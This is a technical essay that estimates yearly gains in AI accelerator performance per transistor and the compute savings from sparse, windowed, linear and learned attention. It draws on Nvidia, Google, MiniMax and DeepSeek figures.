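The best-known breakdown of chip progress compares the K20X of 2012 with the H100. The K20X performed 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. Dally divides this gain into factors of 16, 12.5, 2.5 and 2. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the Blackwell B200, with a gain of 5,000 times in twelve years.

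| Source of the gain | Ten years | Yearly factor | Twelve years | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 1.32 | 32 | 1.33 |
| Instructions | 12.5 | 1.29 | 12.5 | 1.23 |
| Process technology | 2.5 | 1.10 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 1.07 | 2 | 1.06 |
| Larger silicon area | none | none | 2 | 1.06 |
| Product | 1,000 | 2.00 | 4,800 | 2.03 |

The two totals compare different kinds of operations. The K20X figure is for FP32, the H100 figure for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, and the B200 figure for 4-bit numbers. A program that needs ordinary FP32 arithmetic has gained much less. Nvidia gives 130 trillion FP32 operations per second for Rubin. That is 33 times the K20X's speed after 14 years, or an average of 1.28 times a year.

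The factor for instructions is the same in both versions. Peak speed rose fivefold between the H100 and the B200, and Dally's factors for that rise are 2 for a shorter number format, 2 for more silicon and 1.2 for a better process. Instructions contributed nothing, as one would expect from his energy table.

Dally credits process technology with a gain of only 2.5 times over the whole decade, although the number of transistors grew by a factor of 5.2 from the P100 to the H100 alone. He must therefore mean something narrower than the number of transistors, probably the energy each operation takes. Much of the benefit of having more transistors is then included in his factors for formats and instructions, since the extra multipliers require transistors. Multiplying his 16 × 12.5 by a gain in transistor count would count some of that benefit twice.

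Energy efficiency rose less than speed. Dally estimates that it improved 1,250-fold in twelve years, or 1.81-fold a year. The gap between the two gains implies that the newer chip draws about four times the power. The annual rate still includes the process gain and the gain from moving to 4-bit numbers.

### Is the gain 1.5 to 1.6 a year?

Suppose a forecaster estimates that "new instructions" give a gain of a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 a year, which compounds to between 58 and 110 over ten years. That is much too high if the forecaster means only instructions, for which Dally's ten-year factor is 12.5. If the forecaster is also counting number formats, the estimate is too low, because Dally's factor for the two together is 200, or 1.70 a year. However, some of that 200 comes from extra transistors.

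Nvidia's published peak speeds allow a cleaner test. The table shows each chip's peak speed, excluding sparsity, divided by its number of transistors. The speeds for the first three chips come from Dally's 2021 talk, the H100's from his 2023 talk, and Rubin's from Nvidia.

| Accelerator | Year | Format | Trillion operations per second | Per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | FP16 | 21.3 | 1.4 |
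| V100 | 2017 | FP16 | 125 | 6.0 |
| A100 | 2020 | FP16 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | FP16 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| H100 | 2022 | FP8 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Rubin | 2026 | FP16 | 4,000 | 11.9 |
| Rubin | 2026 | FP8 | 17,500 | 52 |
| Rubin | 2026 | NVFP4 | 35,000 | 104 |

Speed per transistor rose 75-fold in the ten years from the P100 in FP16 to Rubin in NVFP4, or by a factor of 1.54 a year. A yearly factor of 1.5 to 1.6 therefore describes the past decade well, provided that it covers instructions and formats together and measures the gain per transistor. An estimator can then multiply it by growth in the number of transistors without double counting.

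The 75-fold gain was very uneven. The V100 introduced tensor cores, and 16-bit speed per transistor rose 4.3 times in one year. It only doubled over the next nine years, entirely because of the H100, and has fallen slightly since that chip. The remaining factor of 8.75 is the ratio of Rubin's NVFP4 speed to its FP16 speed, so developers whose models still need 16-bit arithmetic don't benefit from it.

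### Estimates with the format held constant

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit performance rose 36% a year across the AI chips in Epoch AI's database, and that FP32 performance followed a similar trend. He treats tensor cores and shorter number formats as additional improvements. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives the same doubling time of 2.3 years for FP32 performance, with an interval from 2.1 to 2.6 years. FP32 energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs, growing by a factor of 1.26 a year.

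Growth in transistors accounts for most of the factor of 1.36 for a whole chip, so design can account for only a little. One forecaster's rough breakdown, with format and sparsity held constant, has operations per second per unit of chip area growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, with 1.25 from transistor density and about 1.1 from design. Data from Nvidia's chips fit the design figure fairly well, since 16-bit speed per transistor doubled over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, a factor of 1.08 a year.

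The peak speed of Google's chips has grown faster when each chip is measured whole. Hennessy's *Hurdles on the road to AGI* lists peak speeds in BF16, a 16-bit format, that rise from 46 trillion operations per second for the TPU v2 to 2,300 trillion for the v7, a 50-fold increase in about eight years, or a factor of 1.63 a year. TPUs had matrix units from the start, so the increase doesn't include a step like the one from the P100 to the V100. But the v7 combines several dies, so the increase includes the effect of added silicon and power. The annual factor is close to the 1.5 to 1.6 estimate only by coincidence, and a forecaster who treated it as a pure design gain would again count transistors twice.

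### Rubin compared with Blackwell

At Rubin's launch, Nvidia promised five times the inference speed and 3.5 times the training speed of the Blackwell GB200, both in NVFP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors. Dividing the speedups by 1.6 leaves gains of about 3.1 times for inference and 2.2 times for training that the extra transistors don't explain.

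The fivefold inference figure is probably too high, because it appears to compare a sparse speed for Rubin with a dense speed for Blackwell. Nvidia's specifications list Rubin's 50 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for inference as sparse and its 35 petaflops for training as dense. The fivefold claim compares the 50 with 10 petaflops for Blackwell, a figure that also appears in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). But Dally gives the B200 a 4-bit speed of 20 petaflops. His A100 and H100 figures include sparsity, so the 20 very likely does too, which would make 10 the dense speed.

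| Comparison in NVFP4 | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain | Gain per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Blackwell, sparse Rubin | 10 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 5 | 3.1 |
| Both dense | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Both sparse | 20 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Nvidia can argue that Rubin's sparsity is easier to use than Blackwell's, so a customer who ran dense operations on Blackwell would run sparse ones on Rubin. Whether that is true depends on the model. Comparing dense performance on both chips avoids this assumption and gives a gain of 2.2 times in two years, or 1.47 times per year.

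The estimated gain also depends on which Blackwell chip Rubin is compared with. Lockwood's notes on Rubin record a claim of 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack, which implies about 15 petaflops for each GB300. Yet the GB300 has the same number of transistors as the GB200. If the 15 petaflops is a dense speed, Rubin's dense gain over the GB300 is 2.3 times, or 1.4 times per transistor.

Designers achieve part of this gain by giving up speed in other formats. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in dense NVFP4, but it reaches only 4 petaflops in FP16. If Blackwell runs FP16 at half its dense FP8 speed, as the H100 does, its FP16 speed is about 2.5 petaflops. Rubin is then 1.6 times as fast, which only matches its increase in transistors. The sacrifice is larger for integer formats. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Kampman, 2026) lists 250 trillion 8-bit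 integer operations per second for Rubin, an eighth of what the H100 can do, so software built around 8-bit integers would run slower on the newer chip.

### Are these gains used up?

Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI is known for his work on quantization, which converts models to shorter number formats. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that GPUs are close to their limits. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarises his argument as based on physical constraints, especially constraints on moving data between memory and processor. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) says that he left quantization research in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing. He adds that Nvidia has built his findings on low-bit inference into Blackwell.

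The figures for each source of gain support his view. A designer can introduce matrix instructions only once, and removing the remaining overhead would gain at most a factor of 1.3. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible, which would leave a single bit. Each halving also saves less on arithmetic than the one before, because the adder and the register for the running total don't shrink with the multiplier. Doubling the silicon in a package doubles its speed but also roughly doubles its cost.

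Dan Fu of the University of California San Diego, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later that there was plenty of room for improvement. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Training in 4-bit formats was still to come, and the models then in use had been trained on older chips.

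Fu's figures are consistent with Nvidia's experience. Dally reports that better software alone made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training benchmarks within two and a half years. A developer who raises utilization from 20% to 40% gets twice the useful work from a chip, but an estimator should count that as better use of peak speed. Such gains don't restore the growth in peak speed, and from 20% utilization, even perfect software could gain only a factor of five.

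The best argument against Dettmers is the historical record. In 2021, Dally reported a 317-fold gain in eight years, slightly more than a doubling each year. Three years later, the twelve-year rate was about the same, although new instructions had stopped contributing. Nvidia had replaced their contribution with FP4, which halved the bits per number, and a second die, which doubled the silicon. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, that Dally expects such replacements to keep coming. Dally may be right, but Nvidia can't halve the bits many more times.

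### What designers still propose

Dally's most developed proposal is to store the logarithm of a number instead of the number itself. To multiply two numbers, a chip only has to add their logarithms. A 6-bit addition takes 20 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), while an 8-bit multiplication takes 200. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them back first, but Dally arranges the sum so that most of the conversion happens once, at the end. By his estimate, the complete circuit would use 33 units of energy, compared with 198 for the 8-bit integer version.

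That sixfold saving is relative to 8-bit integers, but chips have adopted newer formats since 2021. His comparison of accuracy also uses an outdated baseline. With four bits, the worst rounding error is 33% for integers, 13% for floating point and 9% for logarithmic numbers. Nvidia now uses 4-bit floating point, so the gain in accuracy from switching to logarithmic numbers would be small, though the energy saving might still be worthwhile.

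Dally also proposes leaving more zeros than the 2:4 pattern does, and arranging calculations so that data travels a shorter distance. By his figures, reading 32 bits takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a larger memory on the same chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Keeping data local can therefore save more energy than another change to the multiplier. In 2024, Dally expected a further tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement together, but didn't say by when. That would be a factor of 1.58 a year if it took five years, or 1.26 a year if it took ten.

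Some designers avoid separate memory chips. The Groq LPU keeps a model's parameters in on-chip memory and moves 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times as much as a B200, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. Because on-chip memory takes up a lot of area, an operator has to split a large model across many chips. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips alongside Rubin and projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters. If such designs become common, peak operations per second will be a poor guide to progress in inference.

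A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that he ignored analog hardware, such as memristors, which might be orders of magnitude more efficient. No analog chip yet competes with GPUs in training large models, so including analog hardware in a three-year estimate would be unwise.

### A yearly factor for the next three years

The period since the H100 is a better guide than the whole decade because it doesn't include the arrival of tensor cores. From the H100 in FP8 to Rubin in NVFP4, dense speed per transistor rose by a factor of 4.2 in four years, or a factor of 1.43 a year. The shorter format contributed a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 2.1, or 1.20 a year, came from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

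A developer who already runs a model in 4 bits can count on only the second kind of gain, so a reasonable central estimate is a factor of 1.2 a year, or 1.7 over three years. The yearly factor could be closer to 1.1 if designers run out of other circuits to sacrifice, as the 16-bit figures suggest they eventually will. A developer who moves from FP8 to a 4-bit format during those three years gains up to another factor of two, which would raise the yearly factor to as much as about 1.5. A factor of 1.6 a year would require designers who kept the same format to increase speed per transistor by a factor of 4.1 over three years, rather than the 1.7 in the central estimate.

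## Estimating the gain from sparse and learned attention

How much computation a more efficient form of attention saves depends mostly on context length. In the example below, the same method saves 3% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 86% at a million, so an estimate has to start with attention's share of the total.

### How attention works

A transformer has several dozen layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. Each token enters a layer as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The layer multiplies this list by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value.

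To process a token, the layer compares its query with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer then uses these weights to average the values:

weight of token s = exp(q · kₛ ÷ √dₕ) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all tokens so far)

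output = sum of (weight of token s × vₛ)

A layer does this in many heads in parallel. Each head has its own shorter query, key and value, each dₕ numbers long, often 128. A fourth matrix combines the heads' results.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change while a model generates text, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In a model with a width of 8,192, 80 layers and about 64 billion parameters, each token adds 2.6 megabytes to the cache at 16 bits per number. A context of 131,072 tokens fills 344 gigabytes, 2.7 times as much as the parameters. Most recent models therefore use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If the model's 64 heads share eight sets, the cache shrinks to 43 gigabytes. The number of operations hardly changes, because each head still compares its own queries with every key.

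### Attention's share of the work

In a standard dense transformer, the four attention matrices in a layer have d² parameters each and the two feed-forward matrices have 4d² each. That makes 12d² parameters, or 24d² FLOP per token at 2 FLOP per parameter. With L tokens in the context, computing the scores takes another 2Ld FLOP and averaging the values takes 2Ld more. Attention's share of the work for the next token is therefore

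share = 4Ld ÷ (24d² + 4Ld) = L ÷ (6d + L)

The number of layers cancels out. "Attention" here means only the work on pairs of tokens, because the four matrices take the same compute per token at any context length. The formula also ignores softmax and the final step that picks a word, which use little of the compute in a large model.

For d = 8,192, attention's share of the work is 4,096 ÷ 53,248, or 8%, at a context of 4,096 tokens. At 131,072 tokens it is 131,072 ÷ 180,224, or 73%. The share reaches half at 6d, or 49,152 tokens. These figures apply to a token generated at the end of the context. When a model reads a prompt, the average token has only half the prompt before it, so attention makes up 57% of the work for a prompt of 131,072 tokens.

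Attention takes a much larger share of the computation in mixture-of-experts models. These models divide the feed-forward step into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, which reduces the other work but not the work of attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. It has 41 layers, each with 64 attention heads of 128 numbers. With full attention, each token in the context adds 4 × 41 × 64 × 128 = 1.34 million FLOP, while the active parameters take about 12 billion FLOP. Attention therefore reaches half of the work at only about 8,900 tokens of context.

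### What reading fewer tokens saves

Suppose each token attends to only 2,048 selected tokens instead of all L tokens in the context. The dense model's compute per token then falls from 6d + L to 6d + 2,048, in units of 4d FLOP per layer. At 4,096 tokens the gain is 53,248 ÷ 51,200, or 1.04. At 131,072 tokens it is 180,224 ÷ 51,200, or 3.5. By Amdahl's law, the gain at that length would be only 3.7 even if attention took no compute.

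But a selector has to choose the 2,048 tokens, and if it scores the whole context, its computation is still proportional to L. If it needs a tenth as much computation per token as full attention, it adds 13,107 units at the long context, and the gain falls from 3.5 to 2.8.

| Context in tokens | Attention's share, dense model | Attention's share, MiniMax's model | Gain in dense model, free selector | Gain in dense model, selector at a tenth |
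|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8% | 31% | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 32,768 | 40% | 79% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 131,072 | 73% | 94% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 96% | 99% | 21 | 7.0 |

The assumption that the selector needs a tenth of the FLOP of full attention is reasonable but not exact. *IndexCache* (2026) describes the selector in DeepSeek's models as needing about an order of magnitude less compute than their main attention. The selector in MiniMax's model needs about 1/32 of the FLOP of full attention. Using 1/32 instead of a tenth would raise the gain at 131,072 tokens from 2.8 to 3.3. For MiniMax's mixture-of-experts model at the same length, it would raise the gain from 5.8 to 9.3.

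All of these gains are in FLOP. When memory limits the speed of generation, the amount of cache that the chip reads matters more.

### FlashAttention computes the same result

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't skip any tokens, although it often appears in lists of efficient attention methods. In the plain method, a GPU writes the table of scores to its main memory, reads it back to apply softmax and reads it again to average the values. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, one head's table has 17 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes at 16 bits each. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit into on-chip memory and keeps a running total for the softmax, so the GPU never stores the full table.

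FlashAttention gives the same output as plain attention apart from rounding, and the FLOP count in the formula doesn't change. It is faster because it moves less data to and from memory, so an estimator should count the gain as better use of a chip's peak speed. Other attention methods should be compared with FlashAttention, because nearly every developer already uses it. A sparse method that is ten times as fast as plain attention may be hardly faster than FlashAttention.

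### Sliding windows

The simplest way to skip tokens is to let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens. This needs no selector, and the compute per token stops growing once the context is longer than w. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer passes it along by up to one window, but it may be lost over many layers.

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) tests a sliding-window method on problems that need long chains of reasoning. The scores below are from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

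| Window in tokens | Score | Average answer in tokens | Tokens per second at 32K | Tokens per second at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7 | 47,643 | 8,973 | 8,737 |
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 29,943 | 5,479 | 5,224 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 | 19,373 | 3,291 | 2,788 |
| Full attention | 34.2 | 19,158 | 1,477 | 448 |

At 128K, the smallest window generates tokens almost 20 times as fast as full attention. But its answers are 2.5 times as long and more often wrong, so its token speed greatly overstates its advantage. The answers average between 19,000 and 48,000 tokens, so the speeds at 32K are more relevant. At those speeds, the smallest window finishes an answer about 2.4 times as fast as full attention, and the 8,192-token window about 2.2 times as fast with no loss in score.

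Developers usually combine window layers with some layers of full attention. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that such hybrids can match or beat models with full attention in every layer if they have a learned "attention sink". This is an extra term in the softmax denominator that lets a head give almost no weight to any token. In earlier models, very small windows or too few full-attention layers had substantially reduced performance, especially on long texts.

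### Linear and hybrid attention

Linear attention gets rid of the growing cache. Each head keeps a table S of fixed size and updates it with every token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update for one version, Lightning Attention:

S(new) = γ × S(old) + v kᵀ

Here v kᵀ is the table of all products of a number in v with a number in k, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that reduces the contribution of older tokens. To read from S, the layer multiplies it by the query q. This works because, without softmax, a sum of values weighted by q · k equals one matrix multiplied by q, so the layer can build the matrix as it processes each token. With heads of 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries however long the text becomes, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens.

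In exchange, the model can no longer look up an individual token. Everything it has read shares the same 16,384 entries, so a name or number from far back may be lost. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and compared 11 high-performing models with openly available parameters. They found growing use of hybrids, which mix different kinds of layers, but no convergence on one design. Direct lookup of tokens persists in the strongest models.

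Kimi Linear, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three linear layers for every layer of full attention. Its linear layers use a more selective update that can overwrite old entries instead of only letting them fade. Even if the linear layers needed no memory or computation, the cache and the attention work would fall only to a quarter, because one layer in four still uses full attention. The dense model above would then gain a factor of 2.2 at 131,072 tokens and 3.5 at a million. At a million tokens, that is half the gain from choosing 2,048 tokens with a selector that does a tenth of the work, because the remaining full layers still read the whole context.

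### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax adopted a hybrid early, combining Lightning Attention with full attention in its model MiniMax-Text-01. On the standard benchmarks of the time, the hybrid looked as good as full attention. However, the company abandoned it for M2, a model released in October 2025 with 229.9 billion parameters and full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax later switched to a different kind of sparse attention.

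MiniMax (2025) explained that the hybrid showed clear deficits in complex, multi-step reasoning when trained at a larger scale. Its engineers built tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but they couldn't tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in larger models. The software was also immature. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision number formats, and it still needed ways to reuse the stored state of a repeated prompt and to work with speculative decoding, in which a model checks several drafted tokens at once. MiniMax estimated that linear attention should in theory use less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but it hadn't solved the problems that prevented this in practice.

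The company also tried sliding windows for M2 and trained the variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The results appear in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026):

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words at 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words at 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
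| MTOB (translation learned from the context) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| XBench (search) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The losses from windows appeared mostly at long contexts, which are the only contexts where windows save much. A reader who saw only the first three rows would have concluded that the windows caused no losses.

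This conflicts with the results for MiMo-V2-Flash. MiniMax attributes its problem to the model learning early in training which heads search the distant context, which later training can hardly change. It says attention sinks weren't the cause. MiniMax had added the windows to models already partly trained with full attention, so its experiments are weaker evidence against models that use windows from the start.

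### Learned selection

A learned selector lets a model read any earlier token, provided the selector picks the right ones. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model trained with such a selector from the start. For each token, the model reads the context in three ways and combines the results with learned weights. First, it reads a compressed version of the whole context, in which each entry summarises 32 tokens and a new entry begins every 16 tokens. Second, it uses the scores from this compressed version to pick the 16 most relevant blocks of 64 tokens, which it reads in full. Third, it reads the latest 512 tokens. At a context of 65,536 tokens, this comes to 4,096 + 1,024 + 512 = 5,632 entries, 11.6 times fewer than with full attention. The method selects blocks because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data.

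DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), selects individual tokens instead. A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token s a score:

score of token s = sum over indexer heads j of wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights wⱼ depend on the current token. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer needs little compute because it has few heads and can run in FP8, but it still scores every earlier token.

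Picking the top 2,048 is an all-or-nothing choice, and the usual training signal can't pass through it because that signal relies on small adjustments. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to predict where the main attention puts its weight. It started with V3.1-Terminus, a finished model with full attention, and first trained only the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens. It then switched selection on and trained the whole model on another 944 billion. Yuan and colleagues had earlier tried a selector with a separate training signal in a 3-billion-parameter model, where it did worse than their own design. DeepSeek's later success with a similar idea suggests that such small experiments don't settle whether this kind of selector works well.

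MiniMax returned to sparse attention in 2026 with the method that Lai and colleagues describe, which it has used in its M3 model. For each group of attention heads, a selector scores the context and picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, again 2,048 tokens in total. The selection always includes the block containing the current token.

At very long contexts, the selector becomes the largest part of the computation. In the dense example at a million tokens, a selector that needs a tenth as much computation as full attention accounts for 67% of the remaining work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to shorten the list before the model searches it. In some layers, Compressed Sparse Attention merges each small group of tokens into one entry, and the selector then chooses among the merged entries. In the others, Heavily Compressed Attention merges much larger groups, and each token attends to all of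 the resulting entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. At a million tokens, each of those 20 layers has only about 8,200 compressed entries to read.

Unlike selection alone, compression also reduces the size of the cache. V3.2 has to store every key and value because any of them might be selected for a later token. In V4, compression and shorter number formats together reduce the cache at a million tokens to about 2% of its size under grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values at 16 bits, which DeepSeek calls a common configuration.

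The selector can also be run less often, because neighbouring layers tend to choose similar tokens. *IndexCache* proposes reusing one layer's selection in others. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests on DeepSeek-V3.2 in which apparently only one layer in eight ran its own selector, and scores on three long-context benchmarks all stayed within the margin of error. When only one layer in 32 ran its own, the score on LongBench v2 fell by 29.8 points, or by 5.2 if the selector had extra training. Running the selector in one layer in eight would raise the gain in the dense example at 131,072 tokens from 2.8 to 3.4.

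### Speed and quality of the learned methods

| Method | Parameters (active) | Context | Reported or implied gain | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Sparse Attention | 27 billion (3 billion) | 64K | attention 9.0× as fast forward and 6.0× backward; 11.6× less cache read | LongBench 0.469, against 0.437 for full attention |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention, V3.2 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 128K | main attention reads 64× fewer tokens | close to V3.1-Terminus |
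| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 109 billion (6 billion) | 1M | 28.4× fewer attention FLOP; 14.2× as fast on prompts and 7.6× in generation | RULER at 128K 72.1, against 72.0 for full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 1M | 3.7× fewer FLOP per token and 10× smaller cache than V3.2 | no like-for-like comparison with V3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 1M | 10× fewer FLOP per token and 14× smaller cache than V3.2 | no like-for-like comparison with V3.2 |

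These gains aren't comparable. Those for Native Sparse Attention are for attention alone, relative to FlashAttention-2. "Forward" and "backward" are the two passes of training. The factor of 11.6 is the speedup that Yuan and colleagues expect in generation from reduced memory traffic. They also cite estimates that attention takes 70 to 80% of the time to generate a token at a 64K context. If so, an 11.6-fold speedup of attention would let the whole model generate tokens 2.8 to 3.7 times as fast.

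Much of a saving in FLOP can be lost on a real chip. MiniMax's 28.4-fold reduction produced only a 14.2-fold speedup on prompts and a 7.6-fold speedup in generation on Nvidia's H800. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to less regular memory access and the time spent choosing blocks, gathering queries and balancing the load. They describe the test setup only by its attention heads, so the speedups may not cover the rest of the model. Before the model's release, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported a 15.6-fold boost in response speed in its headline, about twice the paper's figure for generation.

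The saving in FLOP also can't exceed a factor of 32, however long the context. The paper's formula for full attention is 2 × 64 × 128 × N FLOP per token, per layer and averaged over a prompt of N tokens. For the sparse version it is 4 × 128 × N for the selector plus 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 for the main attention, assuming that the selector also uses lists of 128 numbers. At a million tokens, the ratio of full to sparse is 28.4, the same as the published figure, and the selector accounts for 89% of the remaining attention work. At 128K, the longest context in the published quality tests, the ratio is 16, so that is the fairer number to set beside the quality results.

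DeepSeek compares V4 with V3.2, which already had sparse attention, so the gain over full attention is larger than the table shows. But V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, so part of its tenfold reduction comes from its smaller size. DeepSeek counts operations in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", and V4's indexer runs in FP4. If an FP4 operation counts as less than one FP8 operation, the figures include some of the gain from shorter number formats, and multiplying them by a separate estimate of that gain would count this part twice.

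### How good is the evidence on quality?

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that train the same model with and without sparse attention. Yuan and colleagues did this with 270 billion tokens, and the sparse model scored higher on seven of nine general benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used 3 trillion tokens and found small differences in both directions. A model trained with sparse attention from the start scored 77.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 76.2 for full attention, but lost about a point on the reasoning test BBH. A model converted to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens scored 73.7 on GSM8K. After further training on long texts, the converted model was 0.6 points behind full attention on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, and 2.1 points behind on the part that tests finding and ranking documents.

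These results suggest that a model can lose very little if it learns to work with selection during training. A model trained only with full attention usually loses more when developers add selection afterward. Yuan and colleagues tested Exact-Top, which computes full attention first and then keeps only the tokens with the highest scores. No selector could pick higher-scoring tokens, yet Exact-Top scored 0.423 on LongBench, against 0.437 for full attention. Quest, a practical method of the same kind, scored 0.392.

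The evidence for V3.2 is less direct. DeepSeek reports that it performed similarly to V3.1-Terminus on benchmarks and received nearly equal ratings from Chatbot Arena users. In an independent test of reasoning over long documents, an experimental release of V3.2 scored four points higher than its predecessor. But it had also trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss from sparse attention. V4 is even harder to interpret because it differs from V3.2 in size, training data and optimizer. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with million-token contexts. If that holds up, sparse attention doesn't prevent strong long-context performance, though full attention might have done better.

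MiniMax's history is a good reason to treat all of these results with caution. The company's first hybrid also matched full attention on the benchmarks used at the time, and its weakness appeared only at a larger scale and on harder tasks. The case for learned selection is stronger than it was for the hybrid, because the model can still select any token, but the developers ran most of the tests themselves.

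### Why a long-context gain isn't a yearly rate

DeepSeek moved from full attention to V3.2 and then to V4 in about a year, but a yearly factor calculated from the gains would apply only at the context length where DeepSeek measured them. In the dense example, the same change on the same chip gives a gain of 1.03 at 4,096 tokens of context and 7.0 at a million.

An average gain is meaningful only for a fixed workload. Suppose the dense model generates 80% of its tokens at a context of 4,096 and 20% at 131,072. With full attention, the average compute per token is 0.8 × 53,248 + 0.2 × 180,224 = 78,643 units. With attention to 2,048 chosen tokens and a selector that uses a tenth of the compute of full attention, the average is 54,149 units. The overall gain is a factor of 1.45, although the gain for tokens at the longer context is 2.8.

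This gain also can't repeat. If attention took no compute, the average compute would fall to 49,152 units, a further gain of 1.10. A forecaster who read 1.45 as a yearly factor would predict a threefold gain after three years, but the maximum total gain is 1.6. In practice too, the rest of the model soon becomes the bottleneck. *Layerwise Repacking* (2026) reports that in the sparse layers it measured, the projection matrices and the experts already accounted for most of the work.

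Pretraining gains less than long-context inference because much of it uses short texts. MiniMax trained M2 on 19.9 of its 29.2 trillion tokens before extending the context beyond 8K. Attention makes up only 8% of the training work for a dense model with a width of 8,192 and texts of 8,192 tokens. The share is larger for mixture-of-experts models and for training on long chains of reasoning or long sessions with tools.

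A three-year estimate should therefore count sparse attention as a one-time factor for a stated workload. At short contexts that factor is about 1. At 131,072 tokens it is roughly 3 for a dense model and 6 to 9 for a mixture-of-experts model like MiniMax's, before any losses on real hardware. A developer whose model already uses sparse attention has most of this gain already. In the dense example at 131,072 tokens, a developer who already uses a selector at a tenth can gain at most another factor of 1.3.

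### When longer contexts become affordable

Developers may use the saving to lengthen contexts instead of reducing compute. In the dense example, generating a token with full attention at 131,072 tokens takes 180,224 units of compute. If the model attends to only 2,048 chosen tokens, and the selector uses a tenth as much compute per context token as full attention, the same compute allows a context of 1.29 million tokens, almost ten times as long. The model can then work with a large code library or the record of a days-long session. DeepSeek presents V4 as a way to make million-token contexts routine for long tasks and long reasoning.

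A yearly factor for algorithmic efficiency doesn't capture this kind of progress. If the long-context task previously required too much compute to run, there is no earlier figure to compare with. If it was already practical, the fair comparison is the total compute needed to finish the task, including any extra tokens the more efficient method generates.

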